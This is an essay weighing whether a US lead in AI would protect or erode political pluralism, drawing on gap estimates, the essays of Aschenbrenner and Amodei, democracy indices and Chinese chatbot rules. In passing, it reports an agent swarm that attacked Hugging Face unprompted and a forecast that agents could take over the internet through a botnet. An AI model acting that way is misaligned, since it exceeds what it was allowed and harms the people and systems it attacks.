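# Whether an American lead in AI would preserve or erode political pluralism, and what the record of national security institutions shows

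## The question and its terms

People who build, fund and regulate artificial intelligence disagree about whether an American lead would preserve political pluralism or help erode it. Those who want the lead argue that American elections, courts and newspapers would restrain whoever controls the strongest systems, and that a Chinese lead would give a one-party state control of those systems. Their critics answer that a large enough lead could free its holder from those restraints, and that American security agencies have restricted dissent at home and interfered in elections abroad.

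The argument for an American lead in AI has had powerful backers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it from 2017, when China's State Council announced the aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, through the Biden administration's limits on chip exports to the Trump administration's talk of "global dominance". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both made the argument in widely read 2024 essays. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on the research behind the article, calls the supposed race to decisive superiority a "dangerous fiction". The debate is confused partly because people on both sides use the word "lead" to mean very different things.

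### Lead, dominance and decisive strategic advantage

An American lead means that organisations in the United States build and control the most capable AI systems, and the next country is months or years behind. At present those organisations are companies. The federal government buys from them and restricts what Americans may sell to China, but does not own their models.

There is good evidence that the American lead in AI is a matter of months. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the US government, examined V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, in August 2025. So by spring 2026 a Chinese agency could do roughly what an American agency had been able to do with GPT-5 at its release. A lead like this gives its holder a head start on each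 new capability but no lasting power over others.

Dominance is a broader condition, in which most other countries depend on the leader's technology, standards and money. David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, described winning as when "the world runs on the American technology stack". Nineteenth-century Britain held a similar position, and *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) points out that British law, language and institutions spread along with British steam engines and looms. Britain still could not give orders to Russia or the United States. A lead of a few months does not guarantee dominance. Drexel thinks cheap Chinese models may well outcompete American ones that are only slightly better.

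Decisive strategic advantage is a much stronger idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used the phrase to mean technological and general superiority great enough to take control of the world. The holder could impose its will on every rival, including nuclear powers, so it would need some way to stop them from retaliating with their missiles and submarines.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb shows how much this differs from an ordinary lead, because the monopoly did not let the United States dictate to its main rival. Many of the bomb's developers, Drexel notes, expected an enduring advantage, but the monopoly lasted four years. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Perhaps the United States could have pressed its advantage harder, but its stockpile was small and the Soviet army was already in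 the middle of Europe.

The argument that a lead of months would give a decisive advantage therefore needs another premise, usually that AI will speed up AI research, so that a small lead compounds faster than a rival can close it. Drexel doubts that either country will hold a breakthrough long enough to defend it, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the gap may already be widening because American firms use AI to develop their next models. The premise may turn out to be true, but benchmark scores can't establish it, because it concerns how the gap will change and what the leader can do with the lead.

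### What a pluralistic order is

A political order is pluralistic if independent groups can speak, organise, compete for power and replace those who hold it. This definition draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), which places regimes along two dimensions. Contestation is how far people can openly oppose the government and compete to replace it. Participation, which Dahl also called inclusiveness, is the share of the population with a right to take part in that contest.

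Political competition and broad suffrage don't always occur together. Britain around 1800 had a real parliamentary opposition but a tiny electorate, while the Soviet Union had universal suffrage but only one party on the ballot. Dahl reserved the word "polyarchy" for countries that have a high degree of both, and kept "democracy" for an ideal that no large country fully meets.

His distinction also helps sort kinds of harm. A police agency that infiltrates an opposition party and spreads its members' secrets damages contestation, even if every citizen can still vote. Officials who remove eligible voters from the rolls damage participation, even if the campaign is fair.

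Political pluralism is distinct from majority rule, free expression and pluralism among states. A majority can vote to outlaw the minority's party, at which point the political order is no longer pluralistic. Free expression isn't enough either. Hong Kong under British rule had a lively press for decades while London chose its governor, so people could criticise their ruler in print but had no way to replace him. We can also infer little about life inside states from pluralism among them. Eighteenth-century Europe had several great powers in balance, but most were ruled by monarchs whom no subject could vote out. People in a world with two or three rival AI powers could be equally unable to remove their rulers.

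People use "pluralism" in different senses, which causes some needless disagreements. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, quoted in Transformer, calls China "a complex and pluralistic society", meaning that it has competing interests and robust internal debate. That may well be right, but China would still fail Dahl's test, because none of those interests can openly compete with the Communist Party for national power.

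### The American security institutions

National security institutions are the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the security police, along with the officials, courts and committees that direct or oversee them. In the United States, the president commands the armed forces through the secretary of defense and the officers who lead the combatant commands. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise but do not command. The Central Intelligence Agency spies abroad and has no police powers at home. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, intercepts communications. The Federal Bureau of Investigation handles criminal cases and domestic intelligence and answers to the attorney general. The Department of Homeland Security runs the border and immigration police. A director of national intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies but does not manage most of them day to day.

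Congress controls the national security agencies' budgets and legal powers, and its armed services and intelligence committees question agency officials, often in secret. Federal judges hear challenges to what the agencies do. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has ruled on requests for national security surveillance since 1978, usually in closed session with only the government's lawyers present. Inspectors general investigate from inside each agency, although the president can dismiss them after giving Congress notice. Nearly all of these overseers depend on the agencies themselves for information about what they do. Reporters and voters have even less access and rely on leaks, lawsuits and declassified files. Soldiers and officials can also refuse, delay or expose an unlawful order, and this check exists as long as the work requires people to carry it out.

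### How large the American lead is now

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into a single score. On that index, every model at the frontier, meaning the most capable at its date, has come from the United States since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The gap is the time between an American model first reaching a score and a Chinese model reaching it. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6, which OpenAI's o3 had passed that April.

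CAISI's figure of eight months comes from a different calculation, which borrows from the statistics of school examinations. Each AI model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then rescaled ability so that every 200 points multiply the odds of success by three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out at 1,260 and V4 Pro at 800. A difference of 460 points makes the American model's odds on a given task about twelve times better.

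As an American government body, CAISI has an obvious interest in that answer. But it committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, and DeepSeek could not have trained on two of them. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked level with American models only about two months old, though according to CFR, DeepSeek's own technical paper put the model three to six months behind the frontier.

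Estimates based on test scores alone look very different. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported a gap of 2.7% between the two countries' top models, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%. China Daily is a state outlet, but there is no need to suspect its number. Scores bunch together when a test is too easy. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and V4 Pro 90% on a public set of hard science questions, but they scored 78% and 44% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. A gap of 3% and a gap of eight months can both be accurate, but the figure in months is a better guide to who has a capability first.

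*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares only the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Both open models it tested were Chinese, so the results are relevant to the gap between the US and China, though the paper doesn't measure that gap. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best American models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, one of which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used only a few simulated networks. The gap of four to seven months is still smaller than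 the six to ten months AISI had found through most of 2025.

It is unclear whether that narrowing lasted. AISI warned that its result could not predict whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking skill that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Later in the year, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index to place GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. On general capability, though, Epoch found that open models were only four months behind closed ones on average in the first months of 2026. If the best open models were also Chinese then, China's lag in general capability was for a time closer to four months than seven.

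Nearly all of these estimates date a model by its public release, which probably understates the American lead. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason, though that is one analyst's guess. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on copying. A lead of four to nine months seems a fair reading of all the estimates, and most of those that compare the two countries are near seven. All are much shorter than the American atomic monopoly, which lasted four years.

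The size of the gap also depends on policy. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from IFP, a Washington think tank, that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. If that is right, part of China's progress comes from following American labs closely, and a Chinese lab would move more slowly without them to follow.

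### Three questions

The first question is whether an American lead protects pluralism inside the United States. It might do so by shielding the country from foreign coercion, but it might also give the president, a security agency or a company new means to watch and outmanoeuvre opponents. Most of the evidence here concerns what American agencies have done in earlier emergencies, who stopped them, and whether those people could stop an agency equipped with far more capable AI.

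Whether a lead protects pluralism abroad is a separate question, because a country can hold free elections and still help overthrow elected governments elsewhere, as the United States did during the Cold War. Political values also do not automatically spread with a technology. Drexel observes that American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but the Chinese government used its part of the network for surveillance and censorship.

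A lead could be good for pluralism without being necessary, if several democracies acting jointly, an agreement between rivals, or a world with no clear leader would do as well. People who call the lead necessary should be able to say how large it must be, and so far they have not. Sacks, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Amodei treats the size of the lead as the limit on how far democracies can safely slow down. But Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody she spoke to had a clear answer. The policies they favoured implied that a larger lead is always better, in which case no lead would be large enough to let the United States slow down.

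## The argument that an American lead protects pluralism

People who want the United States to lead for the sake of political freedom rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from their essays, it has five premises:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, gives its first holder a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The holder's political order then shapes the rest of the world.
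3. An authoritarian holder would end pluralism.
4. American institutions would preserve it.
5. A comfortable lead also leaves time to make the technology safe.

The first four premises form a single argument, which fails if any one of them is false. The fifth is a separate reason to want a lead, since someone who doubts that a lead would be decisive might still want the extra time it provides. Premises 3 and 4 depend on how Chinese and American institutions use power, and both countries have a long record to examine. The other three are mainly claims about technology and time.

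### Aschenbrenner's version

Aschenbrenner (2024) makes this argument most fully in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and do a decade's work in a year, which would turn roughly human-level AI into superintelligence.

In a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, which he estimates gave the coalition a lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that if superintelligence squeezed a century of military progress into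 less than a decade, a lead of one to three years in AI could be just as decisive.

He thinks such a lead would work even against a nuclear power. Better sensors might find its submarines and mobile launchers. Mouse-sized drones might cross the border and sabotage its missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough.

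A dictator with this power could also keep it for good. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who sometimes mutinied or joined protesters, but a robot police force would obey every order. The result would be entrenchment, meaning that elections, courts, revolt and foreign pressure could no longer remove the people in power.

Aschenbrenner says he believes in freedom because he doesn't know what the right values are, so his case doesn't depend on American values being the right ones. People have often been certain of things that later generations rejected, so we should want a society that lets people try different ways of living, argue about the results and change course. A ruler who permanently imposed today's doctrine would also make its mistakes permanent.

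This is a good argument, and it needs only one firm value, that people should be able to correct their errors. But it supports open institutions wherever they are, and doesn't favor any particular country. An American president who used superintelligence to impose a permanent plan on the world would be as objectionable as a Chinese one. Aschenbrenner admits that anyone would find the temptation hard to resist. He quotes the line "time has upset many fighting faiths" from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in a 1919 case, in which the Supreme Court upheld prison sentences for people who distributed leaflets against American military intervention in Russia.

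Aschenbrenner relies on the constitution to stop whoever controls the American lead from abusing it. In *The Project*, a later chapter, he argues that American laws, courts and norms have held up for hundreds of years. The armed forces could already seize the country, and one reason they don't is that generals would refuse the order. He says AI companies' own governance arrangements collapsed at their first test. He probably means November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days.

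Aschenbrenner wants the government in charge of the most advanced AI. He expects the leading companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a single project that alone would train it. The project might work under contracts like Boeing's with the Pentagon. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the Senate would perhaps confirm the senior officials. He would want this whichever party held the White House, because otherwise company heads would command something like a nuclear arsenal.

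The two chapters are in tension. Aschenbrenner fears that robots would free a dictator from the risk of mutiny, but an American president's robots could be just as obedient, and the president would then no longer depend on generals who can refuse orders.

### Amodei's coalition and Altman's two futures

Amodei published his own version a few months later, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, since it helps propagandists and secret police as readily as anyone else. He therefore proposed an entente, a coalition of democracies that would hold the lead jointly. They would secure their supply of chips, keep chips from rivals and build clear military superiority. They would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported them, until even their adversaries did better by joining than by competing. The result might be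 an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Altman put the case more bluntly in a July 2024 *Washington Post* op-ed, *Who will control the future of AI?* He wrote that either the United States and its allies would build a global AI that spread its benefits widely, or authoritarian governments would use AI to strengthen their hold on power, and that there was no third option. He called for better security at AI companies, more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international norms, perhaps under a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He did not explain why a third option was impossible, though a balance among several AI powers would seem to be one.

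In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei still wants democracies to predominate in AI, so that they can defend themselves against autocracies and contain them. But he now ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list of threats, behind the Chinese Communist Party, and he puts AI companies fourth. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens. Amodei worries that a government could get around those safeguards, because AI tools need so few people to operate them.

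He proposes that democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He doubts that existing American law is enough to prevent these abuses, because the government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without violating the constitution, and AI could use the recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties. He does not rule out autonomous weapons, which democracies may need, but he wants more than a handful of people to have their "fingers on the button".

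In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He proposes three steps: each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

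In the same essay, however, he still urges democracies to keep the lead "as large as possible" by withholding advanced chips, stopping smugglers and preventing unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

### Who should hold the power

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Altman agree on whom they want to keep from power but disagree about who should have it. Aschenbrenner trusts an elected government with a military chain of command, and would bring in allies through something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their atomic research and promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Amodei would let companies build AI and divide the lead among several democracies, with inspectors watching the companies and new laws restraining the governments. In Altman's op-ed, companies also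 build AI, while Washington supplies the infrastructure and the rules. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Altman has since named the concentration of power in one person or company as one of the two major risks of AI.

Amodei and Altman both run companies that stand to gain from their proposals. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow that race. This is a good reason to have someone else enforce the proposal, though it doesn't make the proposal a bad one. Aschenbrenner also distrusts company heads. Amodei shares some of that distrust and calls on governments to require outside evaluators.

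### Would the first holder gain a decisive advantage?

The Gulf War comparison allows a rough check on premise 1. If AI compresses a century of military progress into ten years, each year of lead equals ten years at the ordinary pace. A two-year lead in AI would then equal 20 years, the low end of Aschenbrenner's figure for the American lead over Iraq. The present American lead of about seven months would equal about six years. That is a useful margin, but a country like France could still defend itself against American weapons six years newer than its own.

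The lead might compound, as Amodei fears when he writes of a runaway advantage. If a seven-month lead grew to two years before any fighting began, the comparison with Iraq would seem much more apt.

A second difficulty is that technology takes time to spread through an army or an economy. The coalition fought Iraq with weapons it had spent years buying, testing and learning to use. Even if an AI could design a better missile in an afternoon, a military would still have to build it and fit it to ships. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have risen more by adopting general-purpose technologies widely than by inventing them first.

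Amodei answers a version of this objection when he writes about jobs. He accepts that some businesses will take years to adopt AI, but says that businesses are adopting it faster than any earlier technology and that start-ups will displace the slow ones. This reply works less well for armed forces, because start-ups can't displace them. Aschenbrenner has a better reply, which is that the first superintelligences might not need wide deployment because they could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking them.

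Hacking looks like the quickest way to turn a clever model into real power. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within six to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's but more capable might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Such an attack would be a disaster, but it would also hurt the leading country's own economy, and it would not by itself disable missiles whose controls are cut off from the internet.

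Nuclear weapons are the hardest case because the leading country has to stop nearly all of them. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel in 2024, in which the defenders reportedly shot down 99% of about 300 missiles. If the missiles had been nuclear, the remaining 1% could have destroyed three cities. A government also can't rehearse disarming a nuclear rival, and a rival who saw it coming might fire first. Amodei claims less than Aschenbrenner. He isn't sure that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI, and he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. His doubt is a sensible reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but it falls well short of showing that a lead would be decisive.

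In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) poses a dilemma for Amodei. If AI is only one source of strength among many, why would a marginal lead in it outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances? And if AI is powerful enough to outweigh them all, why assume that the United States would still control it? Aschenbrenner can reply that he believes the control problem is solvable, but he also expects solving it to take time, so his reply depends on premise 5.

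### Could a rival simply take the model?

Aschenbrenner thinks Chinese spies could easily get into American labs. They might take algorithmic secrets, which he believes someone could explain in an hour's phone call, or they might take a whole model by copying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

Some people object that stolen secrets are worth little without the tacit knowledge of the engineers who discovered them. He replies that this knowledge is mostly about running large training jobs, which Chinese companies already know how to do, and that the missing ideas are simple enough for them to add. The strength of DeepSeek's later models suggests that he was right about Chinese companies' engineering ability.

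American companies complain most openly about copying that requires no break-in. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese rivals are closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. ChinaTalk calls the whole pattern "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese labs train on the same specialised datasets at lower cost, reuse efficiency gains that American labs have already proved, read those labs' blog posts, and may also be getting help from spies.

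If a rival can copy a model soon after its developer finishes it, nobody holds a decisive advantage for long, and being first is worth much less than Aschenbrenner supposes. The two sides still wouldn't be quite equal, because running millions of copies of a stolen model takes an enormous number of chips, and American companies have far more of them. Aschenbrenner proposes locking down the labs with the help of the intelligence agencies. This might well protect the lead, but it would also make the work harder for Congress and the press to follow. He himself notes that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project.

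### Would the holder's politics spread?

Even if the United States won a decisive advantage, premise 2 might not hold. In the Gulf War, a US-led coalition crushed Iraq's army, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. A superior army gives a government the means to change another country's politics, but the government must also want to do it and know how.

Once an American victory is certain, Aschenbrenner would offer China a share of AI's peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs if it gave up the race. The Communist Party would stay in power and might have enough AI to watch everyone it governed. In his version of the argument, then, an American lead protects pluralism mainly where it already exists.

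Amodei wants more than this. He thinks AI-enabled autocracy is unacceptable even within a country's own borders, and suggests treating some of its tools, including large-scale surveillance with powerful AI, as crimes against humanity. His "eternal 1991" therefore requires the winners to press their advantage much harder. The original 1991 is not an encouraging precedent, since Russia's competitive elections did not last and the Chinese Communist Party never gave way.

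The present American lead has given the United States little power over China. In 2026 the Trump administration held back from sanctioning Chinese companies over distillation. NDTV's account suggests this was because China can restrict the rare earths used in American missiles and drones, and because American data centres depend on Chinese components. A Chinese lead of a few months would presumably leave Beijing similarly constrained.

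A weaker version of the premise is more plausible. A country with a strong lead could probably stop rivals from imposing their order on it or its allies, even if it couldn't impose its own order on them. That would protect American pluralism from China, but not from American officials.

### Would a lead leave time for safety?

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States would race ahead without pausing if its lead were two months, but could "cash in" part of a two-year lead, for instance by delaying six months at a critical moment to check that its systems were safe. The actual lead is between four and nine months, so a six-month delay would use up most or all of it. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is longer than the entire lead.

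This assumes that China would keep its pace while America slowed, which ChinaTalk doubts. Suppose Chinese labs are about six months further along than they would be without American labs to follow. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

Cutting American computing power would shrink the lead, but by less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing than the last. With 16 times China's computing power, the United States is four doublings ahead, and if it gave up half, it would still be three ahead. These are rough estimates, but they make premise 5 more plausible than simply subtracting months does.

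The more serious problem is that no single company owns a national lead. A firm seven months ahead of DeepSeek may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor, and that competitor will make it hurry. Aschenbrenner counts this among the reasons for merging the labs. Amodei would have the companies coordinate, but he says that some of the most useful agreements are legally difficult and need government support.

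In September 2026 that support looked unlikely. Kumari reports that President Trump opposed calls to slow down and said "whoever wins AI wins". A government that takes this view will hold on to its lead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues still want to extend the lead, to buy time for managing risks and to strengthen the American position in negotiations. Their plan can work only if a later government is willing to use that time to manage the risks.

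In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, MIT physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed even from the standpoint of American national security. He argues that if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, whoever builds it first loses along with everyone else, and a head start only makes that happen sooner. Aschenbrenner, however, argues that a treaty to hold back would be unstable. He says the Cold War treaties lasted because each side kept thousands of warheads and gained little by cheating, but in a race that a few months might decide, a country could gain a great deal from a secret programme.

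### Does talk of a race create the race?

Scholars of international relations call it securitisation when leaders treat an issue as a threat to national survival, which justifies secrecy and exceptional powers. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in *Security* (1998). They stressed that an issue is securitised only if someone argues that it is such a threat and an audience accepts the argument.

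On this view, Aschenbrenner and Amodei are helping to produce the race they describe. If prominent Americans announce that the first superintelligence could disarm every rival, Chinese leaders have good reason to build faster, steal what they can or sabotage American data centres. Americans can then cite this as proof that they were right. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war.

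China's official reaction to Amodei's September essay was much as these critics would predict. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily, which called the plan an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance" and complained that zero-sum thinking makes cooperation harder. As a state newspaper, China Daily would object to American chip controls in any case. But Beijing has also avoided buying some of the Nvidia chips that Trump was willing to sell, in order to develop its own industry.

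Aschenbrenner accepts that a race would be dangerous and expects strong incentives to strike first. His solution is a lead so large that China gives up. But an attack would make most sense for China while that lead was still growing and not yet decisive.

Defenders of the race fairly reply that people could see AI's importance without Aschenbrenner's essay. China had set its goal of world leadership in AI seven years before he wrote, and he expects its leaders to respond to rising revenues and startling new models, whatever Americans say about them. The critics are probably wrong if they mean that talk of a race created the competition, but they have a stronger case if they mean that it raised the stakes. Countries can compete for customers and prestige for decades without thinking that second place means ruin. The belief that it does comes from premise 1, that a lead in AI would give a decisive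 advantage. If the case for that premise is weak, much of the case for treating AI as an emergency is weak too.

### Aschenbrenner's forecasts so far

Aschenbrenner put dates on many of his predictions. He wrote that AI would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and this has largely held for intellectual tasks done at a computer. He expected AI to master one of the hardest science tests of the time within one or two generations of models, and CAISI's results on hard science questions suggest he was right. Fist and colleagues describe current AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity.

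Aschenbrenner also thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Whether they will is still unknown, though Amodei reports that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code. It is also too early to judge Aschenbrenner's forecasts of an intelligence explosion by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030.

Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have been less accurate. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds his predictions about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions. Dubach notes that Washington loosened export controls and made commercial deals where Aschenbrenner had expected a security clampdown. Aschenbrenner forecast a government project for 2027 or 2028, so he may still be right. But in autumn 2026 the leading labs were still separate private companies, and the president's main complaint was that some of their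 leaders wanted to slow down.

Aschenbrenner also warned in June 2024 that unless the labs tightened security, key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months and China would match American capabilities. Two years later, Chinese models still trailed by months. Outsiders can't tell whether the secrets didn't leak or were worth less than he thought.

Aschenbrenner's correct technical predictions make it more believable that superintelligence could arrive soon, but they are weak evidence about whether its first holder could disarm a nuclear power. His missed political predictions matter more for pluralism, because his plan needs the American government to take control of the technology, work closely with its allies and submit to Congress throughout.

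## How political life and speech would differ under an American or a Chinese lead

The third premise of the argument for an American lead is that an authoritarian country with a decisive advantage in AI would end pluralism. Many people accept this readily because China is a one-party state. Neither country has held such an advantage, so the best evidence is how the two governments treat their critics now, what they let AI models say about politics, and who buys their surveillance technology.

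### How the two countries rate

The most widely cited ratings come from V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, and Freedom House, a non-profit organisation in Washington. V-Dem asks experts, usually five or more per feature, to score hundreds of features of each country's political system, and combines the scores into indices from 0 to 1. Nord, Altman and colleagues explain in *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) that V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index is an attempt to measure Dahl's polyarchy. The Liberal Democracy Index adds a component for civil liberties and the power of courts and legislatures to restrain the executive. Freedom House scores countries out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties, and rates internet freedom separately in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026).

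| Latest rating | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, liberal democracy, end of 2025 (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| V-Dem, electoral democracy, end of 2025 (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Freedom House, political rights and civil liberties, 2025 (out of 100) | 81 | 9 |
| Freedom House, internet freedom, June 2025 to May 2026 (out of 100) | 73 | 9 |

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives China a total score of 9, including −2 out of 40 for political rights. The political rights score can be negative because Freedom House deducts points when a government deliberately changes the ethnic makeup of a region.

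The American scores are much higher, but they are falling. On V-Dem's liberal index, the United States dropped from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. That is the country's largest one-year fall in data that go back to 1789, and about three times the size of the next largest that year. Only 36 of V-Dem's more than 25,000 yearly country scores record a larger drop. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded.

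The formula for the index shows where the American drop came from. If *E* is the electoral index and *C* is the component for civil liberties and checks on the executive, the liberal index is

0.25 *E*^1.585 + 0.25 *C* + 0.5 *E*^1.585 *C*.

The last term is a product, so it falls when either part does. *E* fell from 0.84 to 0.74, and the published scores imply that *C* fell from about 0.89 to 0.75. The fall in *C* alone would explain roughly half of the total decline. Experts lowered the United States' scores mainly because Congress was investigating the executive less and the government was censoring the media more. They saw little change in elections, but V-Dem scores elections only in election years, so its 2025 figures still describe the 2024 vote.

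Freedom House recorded a much smaller fall. Its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that the United States lost three points during the year and 12 over two decades, under presidents of both parties. The US score is now the lowest since Freedom House began publishing scores out of 100 in 2002.

Expert ratings call for caution. V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the American score. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, show little global decline. Many of the experts who rate the United States presumably work at American universities, which were in open conflict with the Trump administration in 2025. Nord and colleagues say that the United States is no longer a liberal democracy. In a commentary printed with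 their report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators object to its "inflated language" and call the lines between its categories arbitrary, but they still describe the American fall as "the big story" of the year.

Freedom House rates the United States four points above its "partly free" category for internet freedom. In *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) list its reasons, which include mass surveillance of online activists and the prosecution of journalists who covered protests against immigration enforcement in Minnesota. They also note that the American government used to fund much of this research and that the Trump administration cut the funding. Freedom House now consults outside experts on only some of the countries it rates.

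The two countries are still 0.53 apart on the liberal index, about three times the American fall in 2025, and anyone who has to live under one of the two governments has good reason to prefer the American one. But it is no longer safe to assume that the institutions holding a future American lead will be those of 2024. The ratings also support a preference for democracy much more clearly than a preference for the United States. Taiwan scores higher than the United States on both the liberal index, at 0.70, and internet freedom. The Turkish news site Bianet gives Taiwan's internet freedom score as 78 in *Türkiye internet özgürlüğünde Avrupa’nın son sırasında* (2026).

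### What the law allows AI to say

In China, a company that offers a chatbot to the public must keep it within the Communist Party's political limits. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government agencies issued in July 2023, require providers and users to uphold "core socialist values". The party officially counts democracy and freedom among these values, but the measures ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

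A technical standard first published in 2024 turns these limits into a test. The developer must keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by training the model to avoid politics altogether. The model's answers must also be acceptable.

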